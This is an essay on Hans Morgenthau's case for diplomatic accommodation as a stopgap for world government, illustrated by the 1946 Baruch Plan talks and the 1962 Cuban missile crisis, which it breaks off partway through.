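# Diplomacy and accommodation as the realists' interim substitute for world government

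## Why Morgenthau turned to diplomacy: a world state needed but out of reach

The political scientist Hans Morgenthau (1904–1980) called his programme for keeping great powers from war, when no government stands above them, "peace through accommodation". In accommodation, diplomats settle conflicts between states by negotiating adjustments to their interests, while the states keep their sovereignty. Morgenthau set out the programme in the last part of *Politics Among Nations* (1948). He offered it as a stopgap because he thought that only a world state could make peace permanent, and that nobody could yet build one.

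It was odd for Morgenthau to think a world state necessary. He was the leading American exponent of realism, the view that interest and power govern politics among states much more than law or shared morals do. The fifth edition of *Politics Among Nations* (Morgenthau, 1978) still traced politics to "objective laws that have their roots in human nature", whereas world government usually appeals to people who think human nature is easier to change. According to *Echoes of a Forgotten Past*, a review essay on the mid-century realists, his views on world government have long baffled the scholars who study him.

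### From Coburg to Chicago

Morgenthau grew up in a middle-class Jewish family in Coburg, a small city that in 1929 became the first in Germany to elect a Nazi majority to its council. Lebow recounts in *The Tragic Vision of Politics* that Morgenthau, the only Jewish pupil at his school, earned the honour of laying a wreath for its founder in 1922, and that townspeople spat and shouted at him for it. He studied philosophy and law, practised law in Frankfurt, and became acting president of the regional labour court in 1931. From 1932 he taught public law in Geneva, then spent a year teaching in Madrid before leaving for the United States, where his first job was as an elevator boy. He later taught in Brooklyn and Kansas City, then at the University of Chicago from 1943 to 1971.

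Morgenthau came to international politics as a lawyer who doubted how much law could do. His 1929 dissertation was about international courts and their limits. According to Scheuerman's *Carl Schmitt and Hans Morgenthau*, its central idea was that politics has no fixed list of subjects, and that a quarrel over trade, morals or art becomes political once it grows intense enough. His doubts about law grew in the 1930s. Morgenthau, who lost relatives in the Holocaust, held that the Western democracies had neither kept up their armed strength nor combined against Germany, Italy and Japan, and had relied instead on non-aggression treaties and the League of Nations.

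### The setting in 1948

*Politics Among Nations* appeared in the autumn of 1948, and within seven months about ninety American colleges were using it as a textbook. Morgenthau wrote it for the United States, which had suddenly become the strongest country in the world and, he feared, had learned the wrong lessons about how to use its power.

The old European order had kept a rough peace, or at least limited its wars, through a balance of power in which states combined against any state that threatened to dominate. Morgenthau thought this had worked best from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, and Lebow lists the conditions Morgenthau gave for it. There were many powers, which made many alliances possible. Britain could support the weaker side. Rivals could compensate one another with colonies. Above all, European rulers shared enough manners and moral standards to accept one another's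 right to exist.

By 1948 Morgenthau thought all of this was gone. Only two superpowers remained, and no ally was strong enough to change which of them was ahead. A few years later he illustrated this with invented numbers, giving the Soviet side a strength of seventy and the American side a hundred, of which Britain supplied ten. If Britain switched sides, the Americans would still lead, ninety to eighty. Since neither superpower had to fear losing allies, both had less reason to be careful.

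Ideology made matters worse. In Morgenthau's view, each superpower had taken up what he called the crusading spirit, conducting foreign policy as a mission to spread its creed to the world. Between crusaders, he wrote, "compromise means treason, and the threat of force spells war". The United Nations could do little to help, because its Charter left enforcing peace to the great powers acting together and gave each permanent member of the Security Council a veto. Once the two strongest members had fallen out, the Council could not act against either.

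In 1948 only the United States had the atomic bomb; the Soviet Union tested its first the following year. Morgenthau already reckoned that a limited number of bombs could destroy American military potential, and concluded that war against a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would be irrational whatever damage American bombers did in return. He still worried that such a war could happen if the two governments took positions they couldn't retreat from, or lost control in a crisis.

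### Three roads to peace

The last three parts of the book discuss three ways of dealing with this danger, and Morgenthau named each for its effect on the existing system of sovereign states.

Peace through limitation keeps the existing system but tries to restrain what states do within it. Its methods include disarmament, collective security (a pledge by all states to resist an attack on any one of them), international courts, and organisations such as the League and the United Nations. Morgenthau thought most of these treated symptoms. States arm because they are in conflict, so conventional disarmament has to wait until they settle the issues behind the arms race. He later made an exception for nuclear weapons. In a 1969 letter to the *New York Times*, which Lebow quotes, he argued that once both sides have enough of them, limits make sense even if the underlying quarrels are unsettled.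 Courts face a difficulty he had identified in his dissertation. They can handle disputes that both parties are prepared to lose, but the disputes that lead to war are rarely of that kind.

Peace through transformation would replace the system of sovereign states with a world state, which for Morgenthau meant a single authority with enough force and popular support to keep peace among all peoples. Peace through accommodation keeps sovereign states and tries to settle their disputes one at a time through negotiation.

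He rejected the first road as insufficient and the second as closed for the present. His reasons for thinking the second both indispensable and closed make up the argument for the third, which runs as follows:

1. Peace inside a country rests on loyalties that cut across its factions, on a general expectation of justice, and on a state with overwhelming force.

2. Nations have no such state above them, and peace among them will remain temporary until they do.

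3. A world state would need the same supports, and the world lacks the first two.

4. Anyone who set up a world state without them would have to do it by conquest, or would face civil war afterwards.

5. A world community must therefore come before a world state. World community here means loyalties and standards of justice shared across nations strongly enough to sustain such a state.

6. No such community can grow while the great powers are close to war, so diplomats must first settle or ease their conflicts.

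### What keeps the peace inside a country

Morgenthau's starting point was domestic. SuperSummary's *Politics Among Nations*, a study guide that follows the book chapter by chapter, sets out his three conditions.

People in one country belong to several groups at once. Two groups that oppose each other in politics may have the same economic interests, and they usually share a language and a culture. An employer and a trade unionist who fight over wages may worship in the same church and support the same party. Since an opponent on one issue is an ally on another, neither side can risk everything on a single conflict, and both stay loyal to the society they share. They must also believe that its institutions will give them something like justice, so that a group that loses one dispute has a reason to wait for the next. Society also has such superior force that it can "nip in the bud all attempts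 at disturbing the peace", through the police and the army or simply through social pressure.

The state supplies the legal order under which society uses that force. Morgenthau thought the state was indispensable but could not keep the peace alone. When enough people stop believing the system is just, the government loses its monopoly of violence and civil war follows.

The claim that permanent peace requires a world state faces two objections. A world state might collapse into civil war, as existing states sometimes do, and countries that share no government have had long stretches of peace. Morgenthau himself cited Britain's decision in the nineteenth century to give way to the United States, which turned an adversary into a partner. He could reply that such a peace lasts only as long as both governments want it, whereas the police can restrain a citizen who attacks his neighbour. His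 argument is strong if it means that a world state would make peace more reliable, but his own account of civil war shows that no government can guarantee permanent peace.

Morgenthau became more convinced that a world state was needed as nuclear weapons grew more destructive. In 1948 he still criticized the British realist E. H. Carr for embracing a "utopia of supranationalism". By the late 1950s, Scheuerman writes, he had grasped that thermonuclear war would destroy the nations whose interests it was meant to serve. It followed that governments should hand their nuclear weapons to an agency with powers to match, and so "make themselves superfluous" as defenders of their own borders. By 1962 he was calling for "a principle of political organization transcending the nation-state", though a world state was no easier to build than before.

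### Why the world was not ready

Morgenthau judged whether a world state could work by using a test from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill asked whether a people would accept a proposed form of government, do what was needed to keep it standing, and do what it required of them. Morgenthau asked these three questions about humanity as a whole and answered no to each.

A world government would have to make decisions about trade and immigration that nations made for themselves, and Morgenthau did not believe they would give up that power. White people would be a minority in a world legislature with majority rule, and he thought racism was too widespread among them for them to accept laws that other races had voted for. He was writing in 1948, when American states still enforced segregation and European governments still ruled most of Africa. He wrote that peace through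 a world state was "unattainable under the moral, social, and political conditions" of the time.

One can accept these observations and still question Morgenthau's condition for a world state. He held that a world state is impossible without a world community "willing and able to support it". This is close to true by definition, since a community counts as a world community only if it can support a state. His substantive claim is that the community must exist before the government and cannot develop under its protection. Speer (1968), in *Hans Morgenthau and the World State*, objected that Mill had required only a simple answer to his three questions, not proof of a full-blown society. Morgenthau's case for this order rests largely on his reading of the historical shortcuts.

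### Conquest, Switzerland and the United States

Conquest is the oldest shortcut to a world state. Rome and other empires imposed a common government on peoples with no common loyalty, but Morgenthau noted that the conquered societies often survived under imperial rule or even reshaped their conquerors' culture. He wrote that conquest of the whole modern world would produce "a totalitarian monster resting on feet of clay", since the conqueror would have no shared loyalty to draw on and would have to hold everyone down by force.

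Advocates of world government liked to cite Switzerland and the United States, where separate communities had agreed to join under one government. Morgenthau answered that the Swiss confederation grew out of circumstances too peculiar to copy. The Americans, he argued, were already a society before they formed a common government, and a convention of the world's nations would have no such society to build on.

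The American case only partly supports Morgenthau's argument. A people who shared a language, a revolution and a constitution still fought a civil war over slavery seventy-odd years later, and the Union that emerged depended a good deal on force. This supports his view by showing how fragile a common government is even where community exists. But it also suggests that government and community can strengthen each other, partly through coercion, which fits badly with a strict sequence of community first and state second. His argument against unifying the world by conquest is much stronger, because in a world with atomic weapons the attempt could destroy what it was meant to govern.

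### Why diplomacy had to come first

If community has to precede the state, something has to produce the community. In 1948 the obvious candidates were education and culture, and the United Nations had just created UNESCO to promote both across borders. Morgenthau thought UNESCO rested on a mistake about why nations fight. The Germans were among the best-educated peoples in Europe, and they had launched a war of conquest. The cities of ancient Greece and of Renaissance Italy shared a culture but fought one another constantly. Understanding a culture did not prevent conflict either, since Germans who opposed the Nazis understood German culture perfectly well. He believed that nations go to war over real and incompatible claims, which they may understand clearly. He was nearly as doubtful that the United Nations' technical agencies could bind nations together through cooperation on common needs,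 as their supporters hoped.

That left the claims themselves and the diplomats who negotiate over them. Scheuerman quotes the passage that gives the programme its name, in which Morgenthau reasoned that if a world state is unattainable yet indispensable, statesmen must create conditions under which it "will not be impossible". The double negative fits his limited claim, which was only that without diplomacy the great powers might destroy each other before a world community could form, not that diplomacy would bring one about.

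The political historian Campbell Craig credits Morgenthau's later writing with glimpsing a different route, in which a world state arises from fear alone as governments facing a nuclear war of all against all submit to a common power. If fear could do that, there would be no need to wait for shared loyalties to develop. But Morgenthau never worked the idea out, and *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* reports that Craig himself regards the world state of *Politics Among Nations* as little more than speculation. Of the three routes, accommodation remained the only one a government could begin immediately.

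By Morgenthau's own account of the world, diplomacy would still be difficult. It had flourished in a Europe of many powers with common standards, but he was prescribing it for two powers that had no such standards between them. He had written that in a contest between two giants, compromise becomes "a weakness which neither side is able to afford". The first of his nine rules for diplomats, summarised in War on the Rocks' *Morgenthau, On Diplomacy*, was to give up the crusading spirit, which he saw in both capitals.

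Morgenthau thought the division of the world between two powers had made their hostility possible but not inevitable. He suggested that two evenly matched powers might also come to accept the status quo, citing the French writer François Fénelon, who had argued in the seventeenth century that such an equilibrium could protect smaller states as well. Morgenthau thought the outcome would depend on whether leaders in Washington and Moscow put their common survival ahead of the next advantage.

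## How diplomacy works and how it was to be revived

In *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau called the quality of a country's diplomacy the most important source of its power, though one of the less stable. Territory, factories and armies were only the "raw material", which diplomats turned into influence in peacetime much as generals do in war. Anthony Lang, who edited Morgenthau's lectures on Aristotle, argues in E-International Relations that on this view a state can hardly act unless someone has the skill to turn its resources into influence. If that is right, better diplomacy could lower the risk of war even if the balance of weapons stays the same.

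### Four tasks and three means

War on the Rocks lists four tasks into which Morgenthau divided diplomacy. A diplomat sets objectives in light of the actual and potential power available to pursue them. He assesses other nations' objectives and power in the same way, determines how compatible the two sets of objectives are, and chooses suitable means. Morgenthau warned that failure at any one of these tasks could endanger "the peace of the world".

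Judging compatibility is the most complicated of the four tasks. When two countries' objectives clash, Morgenthau wanted each government to ask whether its objective was vital, meaning that it would not bargain it away. If not, it could give the objective up. If only one country's objective was vital, that country could offer the other something of equal value elsewhere. If both were vital, diplomats had to look for a way to redefine the two interests so that each side kept what it needed, though Morgenthau thought the countries were by then close to war, however sensible their leaders.

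To see how the tasks fit together, suppose two countries share a river that carries 100 units of water in summer. Upland, a small mountain country, wants to build a dam that would hold back 50. Lowland, which is bigger and better armed, has farms that fail if they get less than 60. Upland's towns could manage on 40, so a settlement is possible in which Upland keeps 40, Lowland gets 60, and Lowland sells Upland cheap grain in return for the ten units Upland gave up.

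Upland's diplomats could miss this settlement at each stage:

1. They claim the whole river, which their army could never hold. Lowland invades, and Upland loses the dam as well as the water.

2. They ask for a reasonable amount but take Lowland's protests for bluster. Because they never find out that its farms need 60, they start filling the reservoir with 50 and get a war they did not expect.

3. They know what both countries need but treat their own opening demand of 50 as a necessity. They conclude that no deal is possible and stop talking.

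4. They see the deal but open with a threat to shut off the river. Lowland's government would have traded grain for ten units of water, but it won't let a smaller neighbour bully it in front of its own farmers.

Upland's last mistake was its choice of means. Morgenthau listed three: persuasion, compromise and the threat of force. He thought a diplomat who used only threats could not be both intelligent and peaceful, and that one who relied entirely on persuasion and compromise was not intelligent. A good diplomat uses all three and shifts the emphasis as the talks go on. Upland might show Lowland's engineers the plans for the dam, offer the trade in grain, and keep enough soldiers at the site to deter a raid.

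The example is easier than real diplomacy because it gives the true figures. In a real negotiation, Lowland would have every reason to say that its farms need 80, whether or not they do, and the four tasks don't include a way for Upland to check. Morgenthau relied on experienced judgement for that, so it worried him that governments had stopped valuing experienced diplomats.

### Why diplomacy declined

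He dated the decline from the end of the First World War and gave five causes.

Faster communications had taken away much of the ambassador's job. When a dispatch took weeks to arrive, a government had to trust its envoy to make decisions on the spot. With the telegraph, the telephone and the aeroplane, a foreign minister could send new instructions every day or fly out and negotiate in person.

Many people had also come to despise the profession. Diplomats had always had a reputation for dishonesty, and when the Austrian statesman Metternich heard that the Russian ambassador had died during the Congress of Vienna, he supposedly asked what the man's motive could have been. Morgenthau told this story in *Diplomacy*, a 1946 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, to distinguish the old distrust from a newer belief that the world could do without diplomats. He thought this belief came from nineteenth-century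 liberals. It spread after 1918, when many people blamed secret treaties for the war.

The League of Nations and then the United Nations moved disputes into councils and assemblies, where delegates made speeches and voted as if in a national parliament. The two countries that now mattered most had little practice in the older methods. The United States had produced able diplomats in its early decades but had then stayed out of European politics for a century. In Russia, the revolution of 1917 had removed the old diplomatic corps, and Stalin's envoys worked under such strict orders that they could seldom explore a compromise.

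The fifth cause was the nature of world politics after 1945. Both superpowers were driven by a crusading spirit, which left diplomats little room to persuade anyone or make concessions.

Governments could address most of these causes by giving ambassadors more freedom, training better ones and taking negotiations out of the assembly hall. But no change of procedure would end the hostility between Washington and Moscow, and if that hostility was the main reason diplomacy had stopped working, better methods would achieve little. Morgenthau listed the causes without indicating how much each one contributed.

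### The quarrel with Wilson

In his 1946 article, Morgenthau attacked the idea that something else could replace diplomacy. He had two groups in mind. The first expected foreign policy itself to disappear. It included the Victorian free-trader Richard Cobden, who hoped voters would one day ask candidates to promise "no foreign politics", and the American lawyers who in 1946 wanted a world government. The second group would keep sovereign states but have them obey international law instead of bargaining.

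President Woodrow Wilson was the most eloquent of the second group. The first of his Fourteen Points, in 1918, called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Morgenthau found the same hopes among the founders of the United Nations. The American Secretary of State Cordell Hull said in 1943 that the new organisation would end power politics, and the British minister Philip Noel-Baker wanted to use it "to kill power politics".

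Morgenthau replied first by citing the UN Charter. Article 33 obliges the parties to a dispute to try negotiation and other traditional methods "first of all". Article 51 preserves the right of collective self-defence, which is of little use unless allies have made their arrangements beforehand. Above all, the Security Council depends on agreement among the great powers, and the Charter has no machinery for producing it. The United Nations therefore could not act until traditional diplomacy had succeeded. The great powers had recognised this in practice. At Yalta in February 1945, the American, British and Soviet governments agreed that their foreign ministers would meet every three or four months. Morgenthau pointed out that this closely resembled the 1815 treaty in which the victors over Napoleon promised to hold regular conferences.

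Morgenthau then argued that legal methods do not suit political conflicts. A court takes one case out of its surroundings and applies a rule to it. The League did this in 1939, when it expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. The expulsion was legally right, but Britain and France also meant to send troops to help the Finns, and in his view only Sweden's refusal to let the troops through saved them from fighting Germany and the Soviet Union at once. In 1946 he saw the Security Council making the same mistake over Greece, Syria, Indonesia, Iran and Spain. The governments in such disputes usually know what the law is but disagree about whether it should change, and a lawyer can't settle that.

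His reading of the Charter seems sound, and the Council's later history mostly supports it. He was less fair when he compared the two methods' records. He admitted that the old diplomacy had failed too, but said its practitioners "had forgotten the rules by which it operates". That excuse would cover any failure, whereas he blamed the new diplomacy's failures on the method itself. The case of Iran also doesn't clearly support him. Soviet troops left the country in May 1946, after Iran had complained to the Security Council and its prime minister had privately agreed to an oil concession for Moscow, so either method may have brought about the withdrawal.

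### Three vices and their remedies

By 1948 Morgenthau had reduced his complaints to three vices, which governments would have to give up if they wanted to revive diplomacy.

Morgenthau saw publicity as one of the problems of diplomacy. Negotiators normally ask for more than they expect to get and then give ground. If they have stated their demands in public, every concession looks like a defeat. An envoy who has told a crowd that the country must have 50 units of water will find it hard to come home with 40. Morgenthau's remedy was to negotiate in private and publish the result.

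Morgenthau also objected to settling international disputes by majority vote. In a national parliament the losers accept a vote for the same reasons that keep the peace inside a country. A great power that loses a vote in an international body has no such reasons to give way, and the majority can't force it to without going to war. The vote changes nothing at best, and it may make the quarrel more bitter. Morgenthau wanted negotiators to keep bargaining until the countries whose consent they needed had given it.

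He used the term "fragmentation" for the habit he had criticised in the League of treating each incident as a separate agenda item. He wanted the great powers to deal with the whole conflict behind the incidents, so that they could trade a concession in one place for a concession in another. His model was the 1878 Congress of Berlin, where the European powers negotiated a general settlement of the Balkan crisis that had brought Britain and Russia close to war.

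### The Baruch Plan of 1946

While Morgenthau's article was in press, diplomats in New York were negotiating over the atomic bomb in the way he objected to. The United Nations had set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of ensuring that nations used atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan. An international authority would manage every plant able to make nuclear fuel, inspect and license other atomic work, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Any country that broke the rules would face swift punishment, which no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

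Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order of Baruch's. As Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, cabled to Washington, Gromyko proposed to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, while the great powers kept their veto. Each government was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have made the Americans give up their bombs with no reliable way of knowing whether anyone else was building some.

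The Soviet position moved during the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes correspondence in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, settled Soviet proposals point by point. On 12 October the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that its "passive defense" made Moscow look opposed to any verification that countries were keeping the agreement. Molotov spoke to the General Assembly on 29 October, calling the American plan a device for keeping an atomic monopoly and warning that the other side might find "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else". The Americans replied that his proposals did not provide for control. On 7 November Molotov asked Stalin's permission to add permanent international inspection under the Security Council, and Stalin agreed two days later.

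In December Baruch told Gromyko to agree within three days, according to TIME's *Atomic Age The Inflexibles*, but found that only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate showdown. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, all firmly on the American side, had privately complained that he was inflexible. He accepted a Canadian amendment that sent the report back to a committee for rewording, but he kept the ban on vetoes.

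The final vote came on 30 December. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home Gromyko's three objections that day: the report did not put the control system firmly under the Security Council, its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. Gromyko asked the Commission to go through the American proposals item by item. The Dutch delegate considered asking for a separate vote on the veto but dropped the idea. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the ten other members voted in favour. He called it "a triumph for the American plan". But the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan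 as a dead letter by early 1947.

All three of Morgenthau's vices appear here. Baruch and Molotov made their case to the world's newspapers. Ten countries outvoted the Soviet Union, whose consent the plan needed most, apart from that of the United States. The talks also dealt with the bomb separately from the wider quarrel. Lindsay (1946) noted for Baruch's team in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Dean Acheson, the American Under Secretary of State, agreed in November that they should start with the "basic fundamentals" and leave the easy questions until later. Acheson's position resembled Morgenthau's advice, but Acheson meant the fundamentals of atomic control, whereas Morgenthau would have included Germany and eastern Europe.

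Private bargaining might well have removed the dispute over punishments. Kihss thought it was the only major disagreement left, which was too hopeful, since Gromyko also still wanted the ban to come first. But Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority, without a veto. The clause Baruch was holding out for had little practical value. TIME observed then that a country willing to break the treaty would probably refuse its punishment too. Morgenthau similarly argued in his article that if the Council tried to enforce a decision on a permanent member against its will, the United Nations would become one side in a war. A negotiator working in private could have traded this clause for something more useful, such as earlier inspections.

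Private talks would have been much less likely to produce the treaty itself. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and kept it going throughout the negotiations. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up and that Stalin expected Truman to keep his own bombs too. The two governments did use some private channels. Franklin Lindsay, the aide who made the note on Acheson, had a frank conversation with the Soviet official Arkady Sobolev, who told him that Moscow wanted freedom from outside control. Dekanozov (1946), the Soviet deputy foreign minister, recorded in November that the American ambassador had asked for a meeting with Stalin on atomic energy, to which Truman attached great importance, but Stalin was away on holiday. A meeting might have clarified matters, but judged by Morgenthau's own third task, the two sides' objectives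 were incompatible, because Stalin wanted a bomb and the Americans wanted to stop him getting one.

The autumn's events also count somewhat against Morgenthau's view of publicity. Molotov proposed inspection because the Americans were publicly embarrassing him over its absence. Stalin perhaps never expected to carry out the concession, so it may have been worth little. But it came from open debate, and a Soviet negotiator would have felt less need to make it in private talks.

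### Secrecy and democracy

The democratic case against secret diplomacy is that citizens fund foreign policy with their taxes and sometimes die because of it, and they cannot control what they don't know about. Before and during the First World War, governments made promises to one another that their parliaments learned of only later. Wilson thought such covenants could upset the peace at any moment.

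Morgenthau replied that democracy requires governments to publish what they have agreed, so that the legislature and the voters can accept or reject it, but does not require them to negotiate in public. Although he objected to Wilson's slogan, Wilson had come close to the same position in practice. At the Paris peace conference in January 1919, Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, approved a press statement that democracy called for open discussion of a government's conclusions, not of its deliberations. The great powers then negotiated behind closed doors.

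The distinction works well for a treaty that a legislature can debate before it takes effect. The private talks between Henry Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin in the early 1970s broadly fit it, because they helped produce arms treaties that both governments published. It doesn't cover a bargain whose terms must stay secret, such as President Kennedy's promise in 1962 to remove American missiles from Turkey. Even when the terms are public, a legislature that sees only the finished treaty can only approve or reject it, and may approve a poor one for fear of wrecking relations.

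Some of Morgenthau's other views make his reply less reassuring. He admired the aristocratic diplomats of the nineteenth century, and E-International Relations quotes him telling students that "only a small minority is capable of governing". But he did not think this minority could ignore everyone else. *The Nine Rules of Diplomacy* (IR Folks from Times Past, 2011), a long extract from *Politics Among Nations*, ends with his advice that a government should lead public opinion instead of obeying it. Morgenthau wrote that a statesman who gives in to popular passions will ruin his policy, but one who disregards them will lose both his office and his policy. He therefore expected leaders to win the public over gradually, by a "roundabout and zigzag" course if necessary. While the talks are secret, however, voters can't easily tell whether a leader is bringing them round to a sensible compromise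 or hiding a bad one.

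## The nine rules of accommodation, tried on Cuba and Vietnam

Morgenthau gave diplomats nine rules for keeping the peace, the last of which is to lead public opinion. He called four fundamental because he thought governments that broke them could not compromise at all. The other five improve the chances of a compromise once it is possible. The American and Soviet confrontation over Cuba in 1962 came close to nuclear war and ended in a bargain, whereas the American war in Vietnam lasted for years after the officials running it had begun to doubt they could win.

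### Four fundamental rules

A government that followed the fundamental rules would go through four steps:

1. It gives up the crusading spirit.

2. It lists its vital interests, which for "a peace-loving nation" are the security of its territory and its institutions. It then makes sure that it has enough power to defend everything on the list.

3. It draws up the other side's list as the other side would write it, and checks whether the two lists are compatible.

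4. It offers to compromise on everything that is not on its own list.

Morgenthau insisted on this order in the extract that IR Folks from Times Past reproduces. A government that believes it must defend democracy everywhere will count a coup in any country as a defeat, so its list of vital interests has no end and no army is large enough to protect them all. It will see every gain by its rival as a threat and can't judge calmly what the rival needs, so it can't tell which concessions would settle the quarrel and which would only invite another demand. Morgenthau thought compromise on even a minor issue was "impossible so long as both sides are not secure in their national interests".

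He added that governments could once make their own countries safer at a neighbour's expense, but that nuclear weapons had changed this. Unless one country gained a decisive lead in nuclear weapons, diplomats could protect their own people from nuclear destruction only by making the other nations safe as well.

Morgenthau's historical model was the Wars of Religion. Catholics and Protestants fought for about a century before they accepted that neither could impose its faith on the other, and he asked whether communists and democrats would need a Thirty Years' War of their own. But the example doesn't quite support his order, in which governments give up their crusading spirit before they compromise. The rulers who made the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 still regarded one another as heretics. They came to terms because they were exhausted, and toleration grew slowly afterwards. Governments may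 therefore be able to compromise first and lose their crusading spirit later.

### Five conditions of compromise

The remaining rules deal with ways in which a government can spoil a compromise that is within its reach.

Morgenthau told diplomats to give up worthless rights in return for real advantages. Upland, the mountain country in the earlier example, may have a sound legal claim to all the water that rises on its land, but if it can't enforce that claim without a war, it will do better to trade it for 40 units of water and a supply of cheap grain. Morgenthau quoted Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who said the question for him was not whether a government had a right to make its people miserable but whether it had an interest in making them happy.

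Governments that stand on their rights often break the next rule, which is never to take a position from which they can't retreat without losing face or advance without grave risk. Morgenthau's example was Napoleon III in 1870. A Prussian prince had agreed to become king of Spain, France objected, and the prince withdrew. France then demanded a promise that he would never try again. When the Prussian king refused, Napoleon had to choose between public humiliation and war. He chose war and lost his throne as a result.

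A great power must also never let a weak ally make decisions for it. Morgenthau blamed the Crimean War on breaking this rule. In 1853 the European powers had nearly settled a quarrel between Russia and Turkey when the Turks, who knew that Britain and France would support them, did their best to start a war. The example is slightly oversimplified, because the Russians also helped to wreck the settlement by interpreting its terms in a way Britain could not accept. In a later essay on alliances, Morgenthau argued that misjudging an ally's interests had usually put at most an army or a province at risk, but that with nuclear weapons it might now endanger the whole country.

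The fourth condition is that civilians control the armed forces. Morgenthau thought soldiers learn to break an enemy's will as quickly and efficiently as possible, whereas a diplomat tries "to bend, not to break" it, and only as far as his own country's vital interests require. If generals set the aims of policy, they will seek victory, and the other side will have nothing to gain by negotiating.

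Finally, a government must lead public opinion. Morgenthau argued in *Why Public Opinion Matters in the Making of Foreign Policy* that this is hard because the thinking behind a successful foreign policy must at times be "diametrically opposed" to what moves the public and its representatives.

The 1948 edition of *Politics Among Nations* had eight rules, and later editions have nine. The added rule was probably the one about public opinion, because the rule before it, about the armed forces, ends with a general statement of foreign policy's purpose that reads like the original end of the list. Morgenthau also added the book's most famous chapter, on the six principles of political realism, in the second edition of 1954, as Cristol (2009) points out in *Morgenthau vs. Morgenthau*.

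### The options before Kennedy

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had secretly sent the missiles to protect Fidel Castro's communist government from an American invasion and to reduce the large American lead in long-range nuclear weapons.

Both leaders had already broken some of Morgenthau's rules. The United States had landed a small army of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 and, after their defeat, had turned to sabotage. The Cubans and Russians had good reason to expect another invasion, but few people in Washington saw it from their point of view. In September 1962 Kennedy had publicly warned that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, and on 16 October he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. Khrushchev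 had put his missiles on an island that the Soviet navy could not defend, and had let his diplomats deny that they were there.

Kennedy's advisers discussed these options during the first week:

| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the missiles | No immediate risk of war | Kennedy had publicly ruled it out |
| Approach Khrushchev or Castro privately | Either could back down quietly | It gave Soviet crews time to finish the sites |
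| Blockade Cuba | It put pressure on Moscow without killing anyone | It left the missiles already in Cuba where they were |
| Bomb the missile sites | It might destroy the missiles | Pilots might miss some, and would kill Soviet soldiers |
| Invade Cuba | It would remove the missiles and Castro | Khrushchev might respond by seizing West Berlin |

Under Morgenthau's second rule, Kennedy first had to decide whether the missiles threatened a vital interest. His advisers disagreed. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, thought the missiles made little difference to the military balance, since the Soviets could already hit the United States from their own territory and the Americans had many more missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, thought they mattered a great deal. Kennedy worried mainly that allies and enemies would stop believing him if he gave way after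 his September warning. Morgenthau's definition of a vital interest doesn't settle this argument. Missiles ninety miles from Florida clearly affected the security of American territory, but the warning had done at least as much as the missiles to make a retreat unthinkable.

The Joint Chiefs wanted a surprise air attack. When Kennedy met them on 19 October, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force told him that a blockade would be almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy replied that the Russians would have to respond if the Americans killed many of their soldiers. They would probably move against Berlin, leaving him with few options except nuclear weapons. Morgenthau wanted this kind of reasoning, because Kennedy was considering what his opponent would have to do next.

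Kennedy chose the blockade and announced it on 22 October, calling it a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. Khrushchev could turn his ships round before anyone fired a shot, and Kennedy could still bomb the sites later. But in the same speech Kennedy publicly demanded that the missiles leave Cuba, which left him less room to retreat than he had given Khrushchev.

### The bargain of 27 October

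Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 26 October suggesting that he could withdraw the missiles if the Americans promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second letter, which also required the United States to remove its fifteen Jupiter missiles from Turkey, where they were within range of Soviet cities. That day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. The Joint Chiefs recommended heavy bombing within two days, followed by an invasion.

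Kennedy thought most people would find the exchange of missiles reasonable and that he could hardly go to war to keep obsolete weapons in Turkey. Several of his advisers objected that the European allies would feel betrayed. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev well, argued that Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba. Kennedy's public reply therefore answered Khrushchev's first letter, offered a promise not to invade Cuba, and did not mention the Jupiters.

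That evening President Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the Attorney General, to see Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador. Robert said that the missiles in Cuba had to go, that his brother was under strong pressure to use force, and that he needed an answer the next day. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert replied that the Jupiter missiles there would be gone within four or five months. He added that the President could not say so publicly, because they formally belonged to NATO, and that the arrangement would lapse if Moscow revealed it. Robert later said he had been telling Dobrynin about something his brother already intended to do, but Dobrynin reported it to Moscow as part of the settlement, so each government could have its own version of what it had agreed to.

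Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. The Americans removed the Jupiters the following April.

Kennedy had another fallback ready. Dean Rusk, his Secretary of State, disclosed in 1987 that the President had prepared a statement for the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, to make, publicly proposing the exchange. Kennedy could then have accepted it as a request from the United Nations instead of a demand from Moscow. Morgenthau had perhaps undervalued the United Nations as a way to save face.

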